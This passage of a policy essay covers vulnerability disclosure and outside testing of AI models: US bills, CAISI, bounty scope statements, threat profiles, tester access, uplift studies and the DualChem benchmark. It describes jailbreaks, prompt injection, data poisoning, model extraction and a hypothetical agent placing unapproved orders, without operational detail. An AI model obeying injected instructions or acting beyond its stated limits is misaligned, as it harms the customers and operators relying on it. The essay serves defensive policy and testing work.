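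The bill has made little progress, though few have openly opposed it. The House passed it on 3 March 2025, days after several major technology and cybersecurity companies urged Congress to approve it, SecurityWeek reported. An earlier Senate version cleared committee in November 2024 and then stalled, according to CyberScoop's *Senators take another swing at vulnerability disclosure policy bill for federal contractors*. At the start of September 2026, PolicySoup's *H.R. 872 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the House bill as waiting in the Senate's homeland security committee.

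An agency does not have to wait for it. If the example company wants to sell its assistant to a federal department, the department can ask for a disclosure policy that covers misuse risks, a monitored address for reports, and a safe harbor. The department should be more careful about requiring a passing grade on a safety test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules and warned that the blueprint's audits and purchasing conditions depended on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. If a contract requires a test before anyone has agreed how to run it, suppliers will choose whichever version they can pass.

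### Bounties that agencies run themselves

In spring 2016, the Defense Department ran Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bug bounty. More than 1,400 people registered to test a few public websites. They found 138 flaws that qualified for payment, and the program cost about $150,000, or roughly $1,100 per flaw. The Department of Homeland Security later invited 726 researchers to test 13 of its systems. They found 235 vulnerabilities, according to MSSP Alert, an average of 18 per system.

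An agency can set up such an event in months, under rules it writes itself, and it gives officials concrete results to show reluctant colleagues. But those results depend heavily on which systems the agency offers and how thoroughly its staff have already tested them, and they are a poor guide to what a bounty on an AI model would find.

AI also complicates ownership. If a department uses the example company's assistant to answer questions from the public, anyone who attacks the department's service also attacks the company's model, so the department needs the company's agreement before inviting testing. Congress addressed this problem in section 1542 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024. It directed the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer to develop a bounty program, within 180 days and if funds were available, for the foundation models that the department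 was bringing into its operations. It also told the department to write contracts, where appropriate, that would allow suppliers' models to be included.

The law required the officer to develop the program but made carrying it out optional. An officer could comply with a law worded this way by writing a plan and never paying for a single report. A similar provision should include a start date, a budget and a requirement to publish the number of valid findings.

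### Bills on outside evaluation

The 2024 text of the *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators within one year, covering matters such as how often to evaluate a system, what access evaluators need and how to protect confidential information. An outside evaluator would need relevant expertise and could not share owners or employees with the company it evaluates. It would also have to show "financial independence", which the text does not define. A red team that gets 60% of its income from the company it tests might fail that requirement, or it might argue that having other clients makes it independent.

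The Commerce Department would set up an advisory committee on evaluators' qualifications within 90 days of the guidelines, and the committee would report within a year of being set up. Its advice could arrive as late as 27 months after enactment. A parallel study would consider whether laboratories that NIST already accredits could do some of the evaluations.

An earlier version of the bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee, MeriTalk reported. Senators Hickenlooper and Capito reintroduced it in July 2025, and two more senators, one from each party, became cosponsors in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*. LegiScan's *US SB2615* showed no action beyond referral to the same committee as of late August. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

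In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would have NIST run a voluntary program to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Through such a program, a developer could learn that outsiders had already found a similar weakness in another developer's model.

Other proposals would impose duties on companies:

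- The FRONTIER Act would have the government license independent verification organisations. Each very large developer would have to retain one to assess its risk controls, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting* (2026) dates its introduction to 23 July 2026.
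- A Senate bill introduced in September 2025 would make testing by the Energy Department compulsory. Developers that did not take part could not release their models, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
- Senate negotiators have drafted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, wrote Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws.
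- Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal role in testing, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports.

### What Europe and California ask for

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models for large-scale dangers. The two main exceptions are for a model that is as safe as one that has already been through the process, and for a company that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign and remained subject to the Act.

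California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure instead. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. This demand is weaker, but it is easy to meet, is hard to evade unnoticed, and helps customers compare suppliers.

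The EU's second exception points to a possible shortage of evaluators. The European think tank interface argued that the EU and its member states should help create a market for outside assessment through competitions, grants and other funding. US agencies could do the same without any power over developers. Funding a university laboratory that can safely test AI systems for chemical and biological misuse risks might do more for outside testing than issuing more recommendations.

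### Voluntary guidance or legal duties

Supporters of voluntary guidance argue that agencies can issue it quickly, revise it easily and spare small firms the cost of compliance. The claim about speed is the least convincing in practice. CISA took about nine months to finalise its draft directive, while NIST's draft guidance on misuse has had no confirmed final version in nearly two years. Agencies can issue guidance quickly only when they have the staff and a reason to finish it.

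Flexibility is a much better argument. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that it is still hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. A statute that prescribed today's tests could oblige companies to keep running them long after attackers had changed their methods. Handling reports would also be a real burden. If the example company received 200 reports in a year and 15% were valid, as on the federal platform, its staff would have to work through 170 invalid ones.

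If outside testing is voluntary, the developers that most need it may be the most likely to refuse. A developer that suspects its safeguards are weak risks more embarrassment from testing than one that has spent heavily on them. The pledges of 2023 were open to this problem. Few of the developers that Stanford HAI later reviewed strongly encouraged safety research, and no one could penalise the others.

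Voluntary schemes can also become compulsory in practice. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported complaints about the unpublished framework for showing models to the government. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants firmer rules, objected that only technology companies would know what was in it.

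Much of this disagreement goes away if the law treats testing methods and reporting channels separately. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a model for chemical misuse, so methods belong in guidance that NIST can revise. How to receive reports is much better understood. Since 2021, federal agencies have had to publish a policy, accept reports from anyone and count the results. A statute could require large AI developers to do the same without prescribing any tests, and could exempt small firms or give them more time to comply.

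The FRONTIER Act would instead have the government license verifiers and let them choose the technical methods. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because verifiers can adapt as models change. But if several verifiers compete for the same few very large developers, each has a reason to be lenient. Only an attentive regulator can prevent that and keep the licences meaningful.

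### Whether CAISSI can do the job

CAISI is the obvious agency for most of this work, but it is underfunded. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the figure at $15 million and still calls it too little to assess models systematically. If a technical specialist costs $400,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 25 specialists and leave nothing for computing.

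The House bill to write the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call. Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. One left within days of being hired in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's head has since also served as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

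In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, so their account warrants some caution. ABC News also reports a more hopeful view, that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

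An evaluator can gain influence and lose credibility at the same time. Suppose CAISSI tests a model from a company that the White House is courting and finds that its safeguards fail. If the centre published results on a fixed schedule, outsiders would notice a missing report. Since it publishes nothing, they cannot tell a suppressed finding from a good result or a test that never took place.

The centre's weaknesses matter less for writing a model disclosure policy than for other tasks. Writing the policy needs a few good lawyers and engineers, and outsiders can judge the text without trusting the people who wrote it. NIST has kept issuing drafts of this kind through the autumn. Testing every major model, licensing verifiers or settling disputes between a company and a researcher would take far more staff, and people would have to trust the centre's judgement. An official designing a program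 now should have CAISI draft the policy, but avoid making anything else depend on its judgement until it has a permanent director and is publishing again.

### Research centres as assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors under Order 14409, so that they can do the testing. These centres are private or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. They include parts of MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

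Liu is concerned that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The centres would provide an outside check, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government's program for approving cloud services already divides the work in a similar way.

One advantage of the centres is that they already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in cybersecurity. The Software Engineering Institute wrote a standard guide to coordinated disclosure, which CISA recommended to agencies in its 2020 directive. The centres also do not depend on AI companies for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. This answers the federation's complaint in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims rest on tests by the developers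 themselves or by firms they chose.

An assessor here needs to be independent of the NSA as well as of companies, though. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and already pays them. A centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that the NSA had misjudged a model. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost but considers both manageable. Time may be harder to manage than cost, since the government has the model for at most 30 days. The proposal would also leave the assessments inside a classified process about cyberattacks, where an independent chemist could neither contribute nor read the results.

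Liu also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to new models. The agencies could do this with very little money and no laboratory, and without waiting for the research centres. If the criteria included a record of finding and responsibly reporting flaws, companies and researchers would have a reason to build that record.

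## Deciding which flaws are in scope

A company that accepts outside reports has to tell people which ones it wants in a scope statement, the part of its disclosure policy that lists the systems people may test and the flaws the company will act on. If the example company's statement mentions only "security vulnerabilities", the customer who found the exposed contracts will know where to write, but the chemist will not.

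Many AI companies do not tell outside testers which flaws they can report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 AI vendors and found that 96 had no way to receive reports and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among vendors that took a position, 90% accepted reports of model extraction (reconstructing a model by questioning it), 71% accepted prompt injection, and only 27% accepted jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. The largest developers also disagree about jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report them last August, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded them.

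### Listing what an attacker could reach

The simplest way to draft the statement is to list the company's assets and, beside each one, the flaws that matter there. The example company has five assets: the model, the application around it, the tools the assistant can use, the data it stores, and the model's weights (the numbers set in training).

NIST's November 2026 draft taxonomy names many of the flaws. Its keywords include evasion (altering an input to cause a wrong output), data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from), privacy breach, and abuse (roughly, using a system for purposes its owner forbids). The draft also has a new index of attacks on agents, which NIST says allows "fine-grain referencing", so a company can cite an index entry in its policy instead of inventing a definition. The policy should also name the edition, because entries may change before the final version.

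| Asset | Flaws to invite | Name in NIST's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hidden instructions that redirect the assistant; requests that get past safeguards; inputs that fool a filter; openings for false training data | Indirect prompt injection; abuse; evasion; data poisoning |
| Application | Missing permission checks; faulty log-ins | None; these are ordinary security vulnerabilities |
| Connected tools | Orders, forms or messages that go out without the customer's approval | Attacks on agents, if an attacker caused the action |
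| Stored data | Access to another customer's files; private training data in the model's answers | Privacy breach, if the model gives the data away |
| Model weights | Ways to copy the weights from a server; ways to reconstruct the model by questioning it | Model extraction, for reconstruction only |

The taxonomy covers attacks on machine learning, so the company has to add flaws like the exposed contracts itself.

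Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by what the attacker knows and can do. A scope statement needs the same information, because a flaw that requires an administrator's password is less alarming than one that requires only a free account. The example company could invite tests that start from an ordinary customer's account and tests that start from control of a web page the assistant reads. For data poisoning, it should ask testers to report an opening without using it. For example, a tester who finds that customers' feedback goes into training unchecked need only report that.

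The rules for tools need the most careful wording, because nobody can show that an assistant exceeded its limits if the company never stated them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that organisations that wrote to NIST about agent security repeatedly asked for "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The example company could publish a rule for each tool, such as "The assistant may fill in an order but may not submit it until the customer clicks Approve." A tester who gets the assistant to submit an order without that click has clearly found a flaw.

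Most exclusions can come from existing policies. The British Ministry of Justice's *Vulnerability disclosure policy* rules out overloading a service with requests, reporting weaknesses that nobody can exploit, and reporting a flaw the ministry already knows about. The last exclusion is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because it can be unclear whether a small change of wording makes a new one. A workable rule is to accept a variant of a known jailbreak if it still works after the company has fixed the original.

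### Threat profiles

For misuse, a list of assets is not enough. The company also has to decide which harms it is worried about and who might cause them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended writing these down as threat profiles before training a model. A threat profile names a malicious task, the people who might attempt it, how they could use the model, and how harm would follow. The example company's profile for the chemist's report might read:

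- Task: make a known toxic chemical and release it in a transport hub.
- Actor: one person who intends harm but has little training or money.
- Use of the model: asking the assistant to explain the steps and correct mistakes.
- Route to harm: people in a crowded building breathe the chemical in.

How much an answer helps depends on who receives it. A clear explanation of a published method could greatly help someone with little expertise but would be useless to someone with a doctorate in chemistry. The institute's appendix on chemical and biological misuse describes three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with limited expertise. It suggests comparing them by expertise, time, access to materials, and ability to use a model and get around its safeguards. When a report arrives, the company should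 check the model's answer against each of its actor profiles and accept the report if the answer would help any of those actors.

The institute thought detailed profiles were necessary mainly when a model may help malicious actors do more than they already can. It also warned that a list of profiles may be sensitive. The company can publicly name the general harm ("chemical weapons") and keep the list of substances and scenarios private.

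In *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024), the research organisation RAND told NIST that developers needed more specific recommendations than the first draft gave on bounty programs, threat profiles and risk thresholds. The second draft is fairly specific about threat profiles, at least for chemistry and biology, but it still has only two brief recommendations on bounties and leaves thresholds to each organisation's own "risk tolerances". NIST therefore gives a company writing a scope statement useful help in describing the danger, but very little in deciding how much danger a report must show.

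### What a misuse report has to show

Four questions can settle most decisions about scope: whether the report concerns a named harm, whether the model gave real help, whether the result is repeatable, and how many kinds of request the weakness affects.

The harm has to be on the company's list, described precisely enough to apply. HackerOne warned NIST that an objective such as generating an image of some harmful subject is too vague, because people will submit results that technically meet it but miss its purpose. A better objective states the details that make the image harmful. The example company should likewise ask for "instructions that would help someone make a chemical weapon", which excludes harmless answers such as an explanation of the history of mustard gas. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish criteria detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether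 a finding qualifies.

Real help means help beyond what a person could already get, which NIST's draft calls marginal risk. Several commenters had asked for this standard. AI Alliance, an industry group, asked NIST to align its guidelines with the marginal-risk standard in a 2024 Commerce Department report on open models. CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, recommended comparing a language model's biological risks with what search engines and Wikipedia already offer. To apply the test, the example company could give a second chemist the same question and two days with a search engine and a library, then compare the chemist's results with the assistant's instructions.

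Whether a flaw is in scope can depend on the baseline used to judge added risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to take account of existing models as well as other tools. Including a model that anyone can download is sensible, because nobody can withdraw it. But if three companies with weak safeguards each compare their assistant with the other two, all three can conclude that they add no risk. The baseline should therefore leave out competitors' assistants that their makers could still fix.

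The company, not the tester, should make the comparison. It can hire an expert who knows the guarded literature, while an outside tester might have to follow a recipe to prove that it works. The company also shouldn't reject a report because the tester put extra software around the model. CITP pointed out that attackers can become more capable by adding such software or more computing power, without a better model.

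Companies can measure repeatability by counting how many attempts succeed. The chemist's 16 successes in 20 conversations leave little doubt. But if a jailbreak works 5% of the time, a company that tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no successes and wrongly dismissing the report. With 60 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%, and running them takes very little effort if software does it. The policy should ask testers to state how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. It should not set a high minimum success rate for grave harms, because an attacker can also try 60 times.

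Breadth is how far the weakness extends beyond the request in the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are most concerned about "universal" jailbreaks, which work consistently across many kinds of harmful requests. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of these jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The company can measure breadth itself by trying the chemist's wording on, say, 50 private test questions in five subjects, so the chemist doesn't need to collect additional dangerous answers to strengthen the report.

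A jailbreak should not always have to be broad to be in scope, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also trace the US government's suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to an alleged jailbreak that was narrow and concerned only cyberattacks. One request that gets a model to help with a chemical weapon is enough to act on. For a lesser harm, such as writing a fraudulent email, a company could reasonably accept only jailbreaks that work on many requests, because there will be many single examples and fixing each one will achieve little.

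### The British advice on safeguards

*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute, considers how well the methods for disclosing software flaws suit weak AI safeguards. It starts from the methods in the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a beginner's guide for organisations of any size. The two agencies broadly welcomed the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun offering for jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised developers to define the scope clearly so that participants know what counts as success, to look for weaknesses themselves and address them before launch, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce.

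Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies attached a condition: developers must first have mature ways of managing security and handling disclosures, or they may mishandle the reports they get. The agencies also said that a program doesn't automatically make a model safer, and that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. For the example company, this is a reason to accept reports about file access now and wait to invite jailbreak reports until it has a chemist to read them, provided the delay is a matter of months.

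The agencies left open how to judge a weakness when nobody knows where customers will use the model. A scope statement can avoid part of this problem by covering a particular product. A firm that sells only access to a model has to guess what a bypass would allow, but the example company can describe this because it knows that its assistant can read contracts and place orders.

### Disputed cases

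Reports of offensive or false answers are the most likely to overwhelm a program. In the study by Piao and colleagues, only 17% of the vendors that took a position accepted reports of hallucination, in which a model presents made-up information as fact. Most such reports belong with customer support. If an assistant overlooks a penalty clause in a contract, for example, the product is defective, but nobody has attacked it. The report belongs in the security program if an outsider can cause the error at will, for instance by planting text in the contract. Sexual images of children, and of real people who have not consented, also differ from offensive text, and NIST's draft counts them as misuse.

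Some false answers are dangerous even without an attacker. A laboratory worker who trusts the assistant's wrong advice on storing chemicals could be badly hurt. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) asked NIST either to cover accidental misuse or to state that it meant only deliberate misuse and write a separate document on accidents. The second draft excludes accidental harm, yet its appendix on chemistry and biology suggests considering unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. The example company should send reports of dangerous advice to its safety team whatever the user intended, because the same chemist can assess the advice either way.

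The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told NIST that leaving bias, discrimination and hallucination out of its misuse guidance "would be a significant failure", since developers might care less about misuse that mostly harms marginalised groups. EPIC, a privacy organisation, also objected and argued that bias can distort the tests developers use to find misuse. But a report of bias needs different evidence. To show that the assistant ranks job applicants unfairly, someone might have to submit several hundred pairs of applications that differ only in the name. The separate process that HackerOne recommended would suit such reports if it has staff, and could include bias bounties like the public review of Twitter's algorithms that HackerOne helped to run in 2021. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that many current AI programs leave out bias, fairness and misinformation, and a researcher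 turned away by the security team often has nowhere else to report the problem.

The example company should accept reports of flaws in a supplier's model when those flaws appear in its own product. Suppose its assistant uses another firm's model to read scanned invoices, and a smudge-like pattern on the page makes that model misread the amount. The company can't retrain the model, but it can pass the report to the supplier and make the assistant ask the customer to confirm large sums. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that products may inherit misuse risks from the models they are built on, and that a product's design can affect those risks. But the company can't give anyone permission to test the supplier's own service.

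Anyone can download an open-weight model. As the institute observed, once the weights are widely available, a developer has very few ways to withdraw them or stop people from modifying them. A report of a flaw can still help the developer warn firms that use the model, ask hosting sites to remove versions built for misuse, and prepare the next release, but the scope should change. People who have the weights can often remove a model's refusals by further training, so the developer learns nothing new from a report that someone did this, unless it had claimed that the model would resist it. The developer should instead ask for evidence of dangerous abilities that its own tests missed, such as expert-level help with a weapon.

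Flaws are hardest to classify when an agent acts on another company's site. Suppose the assistant, asked to compare prices, opens an account with a supplier and orders 200 chairs. If nobody told it to, the order would probably count as an SI control incident, because NIST, NSA and CISA include breaches of implicit limits, and customers rarely forbid purchases explicitly. If a hidden instruction on the supplier's page caused the order, it would be prompt injection, and if the customer wanted to flood the supplier with false orders, it would be misuse. A tester who sees only the order may not know the cause, so the company should accept all such reports under one heading, "unwanted actions on other sites", and work out the cause afterwards.

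A company can permit tests of its assistant but not of the supplier's website. Testers should reproduce the problem on a site they own or on a practice site that the company provides. The supplier may also need to know about the problem, and the three agencies list coordination with affected parties as a key practice.

### A narrow list or a wide one

A narrow scope helps testers do better work because they know what counts, and a company can honour a short list of promises more easily than a long one. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Hacking Policy Council made a related point about another NIST draft, asking the agency to distinguish clearly between categories of AI risk. A narrow scope also limits the number of reports. If the example company invited reports of any harmful answer and got 1,000 a year, at 20 minutes each they would take about 333 hours, or two months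 of one person's time. Most would probably concern rudeness or mistakes, and the chemist's report would wait in the same queue.

Google also argues for leaving jailbreaks out because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers that users report them through the buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that every repair takes so long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. When they tried the buttons, they found no way to describe a jailbreak method and got no acknowledgement. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, so neither is neutral, but anyone with an account can check what the buttons allow. Even if Google is right about repairs, a company still needs to know about flaws it can't fix quickly.

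The main argument for a wide scope is that harms missing from the in-scope list go unreported or become public before the company learns of them. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 recorded AI incidents. Vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned content that models produced. Vendors also tended to clarify their policies after the problems had appeared in research and in practice. A list written in December 2026 will probably omit some harm that matters by summer 2027.

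The company can get most of both benefits by accepting reports about anything but promising a full investigation only for the flaws on its list. It should send the other reports to whichever team can use them. This works only if somebody reads the reports. SpaceXAI's bounty rules directed reports about its models to a separate safety address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

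### A model scope statement

The example company could adapt this text:

> You may test our assistant, the model behind it and the tools it uses, from your own account or through web pages and documents you control. Please report any way to read, change or delete another customer's data, and any hidden instructions in a page or document that change what the assistant does. Report actions that the customer did not request or approve, or that exceed the limits we publish for each tool, including actions on other companies' sites. Report any opening that would let someone copy our model, reconstruct it or tamper with its training data, but do not use it. Report requests that get past our safeguards and produce real help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Report weaknesses that could produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their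 consent, but do not try to produce such images. For a safeguard, send us the wording you used, the number of new conversations you tried and the number that succeeded. For weapons, one working request is enough. We will check whether the answer adds to what search engines, textbooks and downloadable models already provide, and whether the wording works on other requests. Report a flaw in a supplier's component if it affects our assistant, but we cannot give you permission to test the supplier's own service or anyone else's website. Do not overload our systems. We do not investigate weaknesses that nobody can exploit, or jailbreaks we already know about unless they still work after our repair. Send biased, offensive or false answers to our product-quality address, unless they could cause serious harm. If you find something serious that is not listed here, report it anyway. We review the list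 every six months.

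## Choosing testers and setting their access

Once the example company has a scope statement, it has to decide who will test the system and how much of it to show them. Ee and colleagues advised NIST that outside testers need enough access, independence, expertise and resources. Few testers have all four, and improving one often weakens another. For example, if the company hires the chemist and opens its records, the chemist becomes better informed but less independent, because they now have a reason to keep the company happy.

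### Matching testers to jobs

The four groups of testers are public testers, invited researchers, contracted evaluators and government teams. Public testers work under the published disclosure policy without asking permission. Invited researchers are academics and independent specialists whom the company has vetted and given extra access, and they are usually unpaid.

| Testers | Expertise | Independence | Cost to the company | Confidentiality | Flaws they are likely to find |
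|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testers | Uneven, but often strong in web security | High | Little per tester, but many reports to read | Weak | Missing permission checks, hidden instructions, new jailbreak wordings |
| Invited researchers | Deep in their own subjects | Fairly high, though they need the company's goodwill | Accounts, computing and staff support | Set by agreement | Methods that defeat many safeguards at once |
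| Contracted evaluators | Whatever the company pays for | Lower, because the company picks and pays them | Highest | Strong | Dangerous help with chemistry or biology; routes to the model's weights |
| Government teams | Secret knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers | Independent of the developer, but open to political pressure | Staff time | Strongest | Help with threats that other testers may not know about |

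Public testing suits web security because many people have the skills and they look in different places. Suppose each tester has a 1% chance of finding a missing permission check. If 300 people test independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The company should still hire specialists to attack servers the public can't reach, such as the one that holds the model's weights.

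Having many testers helps much less with chemical weapons, since 300 people who know no chemistry cannot tell a working recipe from nonsense. For this the company needs a few contracted experts in the relevant field, so a chemist should not be used to test for biological risks. Testing safeguards benefits from both large groups and specialists. Public testers are good at coming up with wordings nobody at the company thought of, and an invited researcher may spend months working out why one of them gets past the safeguards.

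Government staff should test for classified threats, since they may know which methods a hostile group has already tried. But they may be unable to explain a failure to the engineers who must fix it. The company should settle beforehand what the testers can tell the engineers (perhaps only "strengthen the filter for this family of compounds") and, if possible, have an employee with the clearance to hear the rest.

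### Measuring whether the AI helps

An expert can judge whether the assistant's instructions are correct, but finding out whether a beginner could use them requires measuring uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have the AI. CAISSI has begun to write guidance on this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

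*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes uplift studies as evaluations in the style of a randomised controlled trial. The example company could recruit people with little scientific training, like the lone actor in its threat profile, and set them a safe task that resembles making the weapon. It would randomly assign half of them to use the assistant and the other half to use only a search engine. Chemists who don't know which tool each person used would then mark the results.

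Such a study is much larger than an ordinary red-team exercise. Suppose 10% of beginners succeed with the search engine and 30% with the assistant. By the standard formula, the company would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ten in each group, it would expect one success with the search engine and three with the assistant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If each person works for two days, the full study takes 240 days of participants' time, compared with 30 for two chemists working 15 days each. A small company will rarely be able to run a study that large for every release.

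Recruiting the group without AI is also getting harder. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that many software developers declined to join a trial because they did not want to work without AI. The researchers think this probably made AI look less useful than it was. They had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. A misuse study could underestimate AI's usefulness in the same way if the people who depend most on AI stay out of it.

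*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by two METR researchers, avoided this problem by giving every participant an AI model. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for training models, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The task was harmless, but a company could use the same design to measure how much a new model adds to misuse risk. However, a small difference between the two models would not show that the new one is safe if the old one was already dangerous.

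Uplift results also go out of date quickly. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined a 2025 study in which AI had failed to help beginners with biology lab work. One explanation for the result was that the beginners lacked the practical skill that comes only from handling equipment, but the transcripts suggest that the models' frequent wrong advice also contributed. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. The original result is therefore poor evidence about today's models.

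These are reasons to share the work. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who suggested remedies such as standard task libraries and testing systems with tracked versions. If NIST maintained a library of safe chemistry tasks, the example company would only need to recruit the participants and markers, and its results would be easier to compare with other developers'.

### The chemistry benchmark that Scale built with CAISSI

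A benchmark, which puts a fixed set of questions to the model, costs far less than a study with people. NIST covers the two methods in separate drafts. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the benchmark draft until March 2026.

In October, Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its February 2025 research agreement with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives Scale's account of it. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts chose 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Each question is deliberately ambiguous and covers a process that could produce something useful or something harmful. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

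Scale tested about 30 models. The typical model answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use.

That last finding is less alarming than it sounds, because most people who ask how to synthesise a protein have a good reason. It is more worrying that the models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. A safeguard that ignores this balance will refuse chemists with legitimate requests while still helping people who intend harm.

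Scale's research lead said the aim was to study how much uplift a novice can get, but DualChem doesn't test novices. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any AI evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports. DualChem measures whether models answer correctly and when they refuse. Its scores can help the example company decide where to send its chemists, but they don't show that a beginner could finish the work. Suppose a task needs five correct answers in a row and the user can't spot mistakes. A model that is right 67% of the time would get all five right in about 14% of attempts (0.67⁵), if its errors are independent. A user who can spot errors would do much better, so the same score can mean different risks depending on the user.

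Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks are no longer useful for assessing new models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. The average score across all tasks can therefore barely change while a model becomes more dangerous.

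### A ladder of access

Access is best thought of as a ladder, because each step up lets a tester draw conclusions that the step below cannot support.

| Access | What the tester can do | What a result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whatever a customer can do | That a customer can cause the failure, if the test succeeds |
| Free research account | Run thousands of attempts at no charge | How often a particular wording works |
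| Model with fewer safeguards | Ask dangerous questions directly | What the model could contribute if its safeguards failed |
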